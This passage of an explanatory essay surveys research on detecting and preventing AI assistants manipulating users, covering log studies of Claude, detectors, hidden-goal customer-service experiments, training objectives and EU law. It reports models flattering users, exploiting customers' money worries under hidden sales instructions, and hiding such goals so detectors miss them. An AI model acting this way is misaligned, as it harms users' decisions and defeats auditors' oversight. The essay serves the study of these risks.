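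These rates describe behaviour under pressure. Experts judged that the simulated user had applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 percent of the conversations they read, and most real users are probably less persistent. The automated judge also had trouble with borderline cases. It assessed the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5 percent of them. Google's Gemini used manipulative cues about twice as often with simulated users as with real people, so even a realistic simulation may give the wrong rate.

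Expert testers can explore failures that scripted tests don't cover, but because they deliberately look for failures, their success rate doesn't show how common those failures are in ordinary use. Developers may also ignore the testers' concerns, as OpenAI did before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### A million and a half real conversations

Usage logs avoid the problem of artificial users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the University of Toronto and others, examined 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for signs that an assistant could leave people "disempowered", defined as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values.

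Anthropic's summary of the study uses the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job, which can be adapted to the nurse. The assistant would distort her beliefs if it convinced her that she was unsuited to clinic work when she wasn't. It would distort her value judgements if it led her to put salary and job titles ahead of things she cares about more. It would distort her actions if it wrote a cover letter that left out her real motives and she sent it unchanged.

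A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to such distortions. One Claude model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. To protect privacy, the system grouped similar conversations and gave the researchers summaries of each group.

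About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when an assistant repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that government agents were after them. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, such as when someone relied on the assistant to decide what was right and wrong. For distorted actions, such as when someone handed over decisions in many parts of their life, it was about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

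The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

Many of these conversations would not count as manipulation under most definitions. Users typically asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer. Anthropic describes these users as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude went along with it. The study therefore covers flattery and excessive deference as well as any manipulation in the philosophical sense.

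The rates are also less certain than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. It chose the same severity in 74 percent of them and came within one level in 96 percent. Coming within one level is a lenient test, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

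A rate of 1 in 6,000 is about 250 conversations in the whole sample. The classifier could have produced all of them by mistake if it had wrongly rated just 0.23 percent of the screened conversations as severe, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule out so small an error rate. The first screen also missed cases, discarding about 12 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

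### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause. It also occurred within the high-risk subjects, so a shift towards more personal subjects can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have sent fewer complaints about bad answers as the models made fewer simple mistakes, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

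Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. The rate was below average when a conversation contained signs that someone had acted against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". This is partly a result of how the conversations were classified, because expressions of regret counted as one of the signs. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they hadn't stopped believing it.

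### What a log leaves out

Suppose the nurse's log shows that she asked which job to take, the assistant recommended the hospital, and she replied "perfect, I'll apply". She may have already wanted the hospital job and been looking for encouragement, she may have had no preference, or she may have been about to accept the clinic's offer. The log would look the same in all three cases, but the assistant changed her decision only in the last two and overrode an earlier preference only in the third.

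The log also ends when she closes the window. If she regrets the job in March, she is more likely to tell her sister than the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations, and actions in 0.018 percent. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds because later regret like hers may not appear in the logs. They also examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't see whether someone had asked for the same reassurance every night for a month.

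### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company wants to catch harmful conversations as they happen, and 1 in 6,000 conversations is harmful. Its detector catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

Out of 600,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 599,900, which is 5,999. The chance that a flagged conversation is harmful is therefore

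$$\frac{90}{90 + 5{,}999} \approx 0.015,$$

or about 1.5 percent. The detector's errors are uncommon, but harmful conversations are much less common still.

If the company blocked every flagged conversation automatically, it would interrupt about 67 ordinary conversations for each harmful one. Many of the ordinary ones would probably be about a divorce or an illness, since those look most like the harmful ones. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 6,700 ordinary conversations.

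Human review makes more sense, because a flagged conversation has about a 1 in 68 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 6,000 for conversations overall. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about a million flags a day, far too many for people to read, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations. Running a second, equally accurate detector on the flagged conversations would leave 81 harmful ones and about 60 ordinary ones, so 57 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same sympathetic phrases cause errors in both.

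Reviewers could instead read a random sample of flagged conversations to estimate how common the problem is. Counting flags wouldn't be enough, because if the number of harmful conversations doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 1.5 percent, from 6,089 to 6,178, and probably nobody would notice.

A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more manipulation. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a small study with simulated users, found that detectors giving a yes-or-no verdict almost never flagged a benign assistant but missed 73 percent of the manipulative ones. When the detectors scored manipulation from 0 to 10 and flagged assistants above a low threshold, they missed 20 percent. Assistants that planned their approach received lower manipulation scores and met less resistance from users, so detectors may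 mostly catch clumsy attempts.

### The same words to different people

Suppose the assistant tells a nurse that permanent hospital posts rarely come up. If true, this is useful to a nurse who has been wondering when to apply. But if she has just said that the thought of unemployment makes her panic, the assistant could be saying it to stop her from comparing offers.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied manipulation in customer service. They gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote the option they would not have recommended on their own. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the hidden instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With them, the model mentioned that the customer was short of money and recommended the voucher.

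The researchers trained detectors to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's circumstances from ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right 79 percent of the time when given only the reply and 83 percent when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training averaged no more than 62 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, since half the replies in the sample were exploitative.

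In a further test, researchers replaced the sentence about the customer's situation with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. For 4,226 replies, this changed whether the judges considered the reply exploitative. A detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance on these pairs, while one that also read the customer's message was right 96 percent of the time.

Reading the whole conversation therefore helps a great deal, but only with facts that the customer mentions. If a nurse never says that she is frightened of unemployment, the detector can't take her fear into account. The detectors also did worst on vulnerable customers, who most need protection. With the open models, they missed 15 to 29 percent of exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8 to 16 percent for other customers. A likely reason is that a reply comforting someone about money uses much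 the same words as one exploiting the worry.

It was even harder to tell whether a company had told the assistant to promote something. When the company also told the assistant to hide this goal, a detector trained on openly pursued goals did little better than chance, and two people who judged a sample of 50 replies were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. Training on examples of hidden goals helped considerably, but an auditor can't collect examples of every way to hide a goal.

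Some harm appears only across multiple conversations. Gausen describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked to AI systems that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. Over time, people wanted the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A reviewer who read only one conversation might have seen the improvement in mood and missed the longer-term pattern.

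### Randomised audits

An audit can vary the position an AI system takes and check whether people's decisions follow, without having to judge its words. The trial with professional analysts did this by using a coin flip to decide which side an AI agent took. A careers service could randomly assign consenting nurses to a version of its assistant that favours hospitals, one that favours clinics or one that presents both evenly. If the nurses' applications follow the assistant's lean, it is influencing their decisions.

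Such an audit needs many people to detect a modest effect. If about half the nurses would apply to a hospital anyway, the service would need roughly 1,600 nurses in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and about 39,000 in each group for a difference of one point. The service would also have to limit the test to choices where both options are reasonable, so that nobody is randomly assigned bad advice.

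The result shows how much influence the assistant has when it takes a side, but not which side it takes in normal use. Auditors can find that out by asking the ordinary version the same question many times, as Jiang and colleagues did before setting their hidden goals.

An outside auditor usually can't change a company's instructions to its assistant but can change what a customer says. Jiang and colleagues paired messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". In the nine open models, an openly stated sales goal raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for the others. One recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost never pushed the company's option. A consumer organisation could act as a mystery shopper, sending such pairs to a real service and comparing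 the replies to find differences that a single reply would not reveal.

### A combined procedure

Each method can cover for a weakness in another. For the nurse's assistant, a company could combine them in this order:

1. **Look for cues.** A detector scores all conversations. Reviewers read a random sample of those it flags and a smaller sample of those it doesn't, which gives an estimate of what it misses.
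2. **Compare.** Auditors replay suspicious conversations without the company's instructions, then with the user's circumstances reversed. If the assistant still seems to lean one way, they randomly assign consenting users to the ordinary assistant or an even-handed one. Everyone records a preference before starting.
3. **Follow up.** After one month and again after six, the company asks both groups what they did. It then tells them about any sponsor and anything the assistant left out, and asks whether they would make the same choice again, which applies the disclosure and endorsement tests.

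Finding manipulative cues in a conversation isn't enough to show that they influenced the person, because in Google DeepMind's experiments more cues didn't reliably mean more influence. Even when someone does change their mind, that alone doesn't show manipulation, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

Suppose 58 percent of the nurses with the ordinary assistant apply to the hospital, compared with 50 percent of those with the even-handed one. Six months later, after learning about the sponsor, 20 percent of the first group's applicants and 8 percent of the second's say they would choose differently. Because the assistant affected who applied, the two sets of applicants may differ in other ways, so counting regretful applicants as a share of everyone in each group is safer. This gives about 12 percent and 4 percent, which would be good evidence that the ordinary assistant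 led some nurses to make choices they don't endorse, even if the reviewers had found nothing wrong with its messages. If regret were equally common in both groups, the extra applications would look more like the result of useful advice.

The follow-up depends on people answering. A nurse who hated the hospital and left the profession may ignore the survey, and so may one who is happy in the job but busy. If more people drop out of one group than the other, random assignment does much less to keep the comparison fair. The company should therefore also use employment records, such as whether each nurse is still in the job, if the nurses agreed to this at the start.

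## How can AI systems be kept from manipulating their users?

Suppose the follow-up survey shows that the nurse's assistant has led some nurses into choices they don't endorse. The company that runs it could change the training so that it no longer rewards the assistant for changing what nurses want. The company could also redesign the conversation so that nurses can more easily notice and resist steering. Governments can forbid some kinds of influence whether or not companies agree. So far, researchers have tested new training objectives mostly on simulated users, and several popular ideas for redesigning conversations are still only proposals.

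### Penalising shifts in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a company should predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. They train a neural network on logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network learns to estimate each person's next preferences, and each estimate is scored by how well it predicts that person's next choice. To predict a new recommender's effects, the researchers feed its suggestions to the network, add the network's simulated choice to the record, and repeat.

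To use these predictions, someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues choose a few baselines that they consider fairly safe and treat departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good change. One baseline is no change. Another is how people would change "naturally", which ideally means how they would change if they could see and take in everything available. Nobody can do that, so the researchers approximate it with how people change when they receive random recommendations.

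The recommender's training score then values whatever people choose in three ways, according to their current preferences, their initial ones and their natural ones:

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{current}} + w_1\, r_{\text{initial}} + w_2\, r_{\text{natural}}.$$

In the nurse's two conversations, promoting hospital careers earned 5 + 9 = 14 points and comparing the offers evenly earned 8 + 4 = 12. Suppose that, by the wants she started with, the second conversation is worth 4 points either way. The sales talk is then worth only 9 points by her initial preferences, and the even comparison is still worth 12. If training adds the initial preferences with weight $w$ and ignores the natural ones, the even comparison wins when

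$$12 + 12w > 14 + 9w,$$

which means when $w$ is above two thirds. With a smaller weight, the assistant still gains by changing her mind.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who became more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions, which gave a recommender a reason to move them. These are the average total scores:

| Preferences used to judge | Ordinary long-term training | Training with the penalty |
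|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Judged by users' initial preferences, the ordinary recommender's results had no value. The new training rewarded exactly the scores in the last two rows, so part of their improvement was expected. It also reduced engagement, shown in the first row, by about 30 percent. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

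For these figures, the recommender trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train it on the learned model of its users. With that training, the penalty also raised the total of the three scores, from 3.36 to 15.52. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a company could use it to choose between them, but it would be a poor way to certify that either one was safe.

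The method also needs an assumption about how people's choices follow from their preferences, and logs from recommenders varied enough to show how people react to different material. With real users, researchers can check the predicted choices but not the preferences behind them. The designer also picks the baselines and their weights. A baseline of no change discourages an assistant from teaching users anything. A baseline of random recommendations isn't neutral either, because people who watch random videos also develop new tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes, and describe combining several baselines as a way to hedge against a poor choice of any one.

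### Giving no credit for changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving the user's changed wants out of the calculation, so there is no weight to set wrongly. The nurse's assistant gains from its sales talk only through the causal path that runs through her wants, and a path-specific objective blocks that path. It scores the second conversation as if her wants had developed as they would have under some default behaviour. If the default is an even comparison, the sales talk scores 5 + 4 = 9 points against 12, so the assistant gains nothing by trying it.

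An assistant trained this way doesn't try to keep people as they are. The paper illustrates this with a simulated robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary system pushes the person in and takes the short path for 10 points. The path-specific system takes the long way round for 1 point, because it gets no credit for moving anyone. But if the person falls in anyway, it takes the short path. Likewise, if the nurse's sister talks her into hospital work, the assistant can start looking for hospital jobs, but it would get no credit for persuading her itself.

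The designer must decide which parts of the world need this protection. Farquhar and colleagues call these parts "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. In their recommender example, they protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good.

The designer also has to supply the default. The most principled option is to simulate how people would develop under a trusted policy. A designer who can't do that can use a rule of thumb about how preferences tend to drift, or keep preferences fixed at their starting point. Keeping them fixed brings back the problem of serving a wish the person has outgrown.

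Experiments alone can't supply the numbers the objective needs, because it requires the mark given by a nurse who has heard the sales talk but wants what she would have wanted without it, and no such nurse exists. The paper acknowledges that for effects lasting more than one step, researchers need additional assumptions or a simulation they control.

Farquhar and colleagues tried path-specific training in the recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues' earlier study, in which users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. The training slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. All three kinds of default worked about equally well, but none stopped the drift. In this simulation, even a recommender that picks topics at random causes some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the same things.

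Removing a system's incentive to manipulate people is enough only if they are what the paper calls "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But if the content that most interests someone also happens to radicalise them, a system that aims only to interest them will still radicalise them. The paper identifies no general way to prove that people are stable.

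### Training assistants to empower people

Both methods need some picture of what the user wants, but an assistant that aims at the user's empowerment doesn't. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions affect what happens next. In principle, such an assistant could help the nurse by keeping her choices effective, without guessing her goal or asking for a rating that it could learn to inflate.

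Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did this for a programming assistant. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. The team's method, Empower, takes programs written by people and cuts each one at a random point. It then trains the assistant to write the next stretch only while a language model's probability for the whole stretch stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of the whole stretch falls from 0.95 to 0.86, 0.77 and then 0.23. The assistant therefore learns to write three words and leave the next decision to the programmer.

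In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31 percent more often and later deleted 26 percent less of what they had accepted. In tests with a language model playing the programmer, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 percent over a standard assistant trained to imitate examples. The study was small, but it is encouraging that people preferred an assistant that made fewer suggestions.

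Predictable choices can still be important, however. If most nurses with her record go to hospitals, a language model may give "hospital" a high probability and fill it in. The agent in the trial with professional analysts nearly always made the same five choices when working alone, though each had a defensible alternative. An assistant that stops only where a model's prediction is uncertain would not have stopped at those choices.

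Another failure is harm to people outside the conversation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the same surroundings. Some of the assistant's actions help both people or harm neither, but others raise the user's empowerment, now and later, while lowering the bystander's. Compared with a reference assistant, one that chooses these trade-offs often enough leaves the bystander worse off. For instance, an assistant could keep four jobs open for the nurse by accepting all four offers on her behalf and withdrawing from three at the last moment. Other applicants would be unable to get any of those jobs for weeks.

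The same assistant might also discourage her from choosing any job. Signing the clinic's contract closes off three jobs, so a simple version of the objective counts it as a loss. But people form intentions so they can stop deliberating and get on with their plans. An assistant that kept reopening the question would protect options she has already rejected and get in the way of the job she wants. Looking further ahead could help if the clinic job leads to new choices later, but the assistant would then need to forecast her whole career. The objective also doesn't stop the assistant from leaving every job open while changing which one she wants.

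### Agency as a separate objective

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew propose that the assistant estimate how well an action serves the user's intent, then add a separate score for the action's effect on the future goals of the user and everyone else it affects. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* says that the penalty for lost goals allows for the possibility that no economic gain could make up for them. Because the two scores are added together, this holds only if the designer makes the penalty larger than any possible gain. Otherwise the assistant will still trade agency away when the gain is large enough.

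The paper's only test is a version of its simulation in which four options compete and the AI system nudges up the value of whichever one is leading. More of the options survived when the programmers put a hard limit on how far the system could move an option's value. The paper calls this result trivial. Such a limit is easy to write for four numbers in a program, but much harder to write for a nurse's feelings about her parents.

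They also respond to the objection that nobody could compute the effect of every recommendation on every person's future. They agree that a perfect calculation may be impossible, and suggest starting with the effects that threaten the most basic rights. They also accept the objection that the extra work would make AI systems slower, more expensive and less useful, and their only answer is that the alternative is worse. They add that people weigh their effects on one another all the time and still get things done.

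The charge of paternalism is more serious. Because people may not notice that they are losing agency, the paper proposes that AI systems increasingly judge this for them. A footnote even suggests that systems that choose people's goals for them might be safer than systems that pursue the goals people already have. Suppose the nurse wants the clinic job so that she can look after her parents, and the assistant calculates that this closes off too much of her future. Telling her so would be ordinary good advice, but if the assistant buried the clinic's offer, it would be manipulating her in the name of her agency. It would be safer to use the agency score to block an assistant's own attempts to steer the user, but never to override a decision the user has made with full information. This would give up some protection for people whose wishes a system has already changed.

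### Redesigning the conversation

A company can also change how the assistant presents its advice without changing its training. The most direct measure is to stop instructing it to favour one option. In Google DeepMind's tests with simulated users, Gemini rarely used manipulative cues when told to help the user decide without favouring either option. This costs companies little unless they are paid to steer users.

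Other measures leave the steering in place and try to help people resist it, but those that researchers have tested have worked poorly. General warnings didn't help people resist the biased writing assistant, and disclosing the bank's interest didn't help them resist the chatbot that promoted the worse fund. People are still entitled to know about sponsors, but disclosure alone is weak protection.

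Training users and explaining the AI's outputs may not protect users much better. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Half then had access to AI advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and they scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the half with accurate advice. Because every physician took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped. In an American study of 457 clinicians, biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did little to repair this. Both studies tested errors rather than attempts at manipulation, and a physician could have found the right answer,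 whereas a user choosing between two good jobs may have no right answer to find.

According to IT之家, the researchers who ran the trial with professional analysts propose that an agent either ask for the user's position before giving its own or present the strongest arguments on both sides.

Asking the nurse for her opinion first would give her a record of it, so she could at least see that she had changed her mind. It might not keep her from changing it, since analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up when the agent argued against it. But those analysts had volunteered their views, and people who have to write theirs down might hold to them more firmly. They might also stick to a hasty first guess, which is no improvement if the assistant's advice is good.

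Presenting both sides addresses a weakness found in the trial, where the agent rarely explained why a competent person might disagree with it. Turner suggests that analysts can do this themselves by writing standing instructions that make the agent list its judgement calls and say why the user might choose differently. Turner also wants to know, before signing an analysis, how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. This seems the most promising step, because readers are less likely to skim past a change from 2 to 5 percent than a paragraph of balanced argument. But the assistant still decides which alternatives to list, so a nurse could get a fair account of the hospital and the clinic and never hear about the school.

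A company could also delay consequential choices, for instance by having the assistant hold a resignation letter for a few days before sending it. This should work well against false urgency and other pressure that depends on an immediate answer. It would help less with changed opinions, which can outlast any reasonable delay. When a chatbot presented social media favourably, much of its effect on attitudes lasted for weeks. To benefit from the delay, the nurse would need to use it to talk to somebody else, and a job offer might expire before the delay ends.

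### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The main ban in Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

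The law covers techniques whose effect is to distort behaviour, as well as those with that objective. A regulator therefore doesn't need to find anyone who planned the manipulation, which matters when a system learns from reward alone to steer people. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans apply the same reading to techniques that a system has learned by itself. They also leave ordinary lawful persuasion outside the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what Article 5 means.

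Randomised audits are well suited to proving one part of the legal test, that a system led people to make decisions they otherwise would not have made. If nurses apply to hospitals more often when they are randomly assigned an assistant that favours hospitals, the assistant has changed some of their decisions. Proving that a technique impaired their judgement is harder, since honest arguments can produce the same result. Proving significant harm is harder still. A therapy chatbot that encouraged a user to take drugs could well meet that condition. An assistant that steered a nurse into a job that took up her free evenings probably wouldn't, even if it did the same to thousands of others.

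Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers meet the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models. Under the code, developers of the most capable models have to assess four risks and keep them acceptable: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing the obligations for general-purpose models in August 2026.

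The code therefore goes further than Article 5 in one respect, because developers who follow it look for the danger before anyone has been harmed. But it concerns large-scale harm, such as a campaign to mislead a whole electorate. Neither text offers much help to a single user whose assistant has subtly persuaded her to change her mind.

### How developers treat manipulation

The leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They disagree on whether to include manipulation. Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. The experiments on policy, finance and health came from this work, and Google reported some of their results when it released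 Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original version had tracked it alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion because Anthropic thought the ability was not yet understood well enough.

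There is a reasonable case for each choice. A threshold commits a company to test for the ability and respond, which a general rule of conduct doesn't. However, the kinds of manipulation most users are likely to meet, such as flattery or a sponsor's hidden goal, are covered by the companies' rules of conduct and not by thresholds for severe harm. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not flatter users or steer them in pursuit of an agenda. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This is close to the disclosure test, with Claude applying it to itself.

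Such rules protect users only to the extent that training makes a model follow them, including when the company deploying it would prefer that it didn't. The customer-service experiments suggest that models vary widely in how far they follow such rules.
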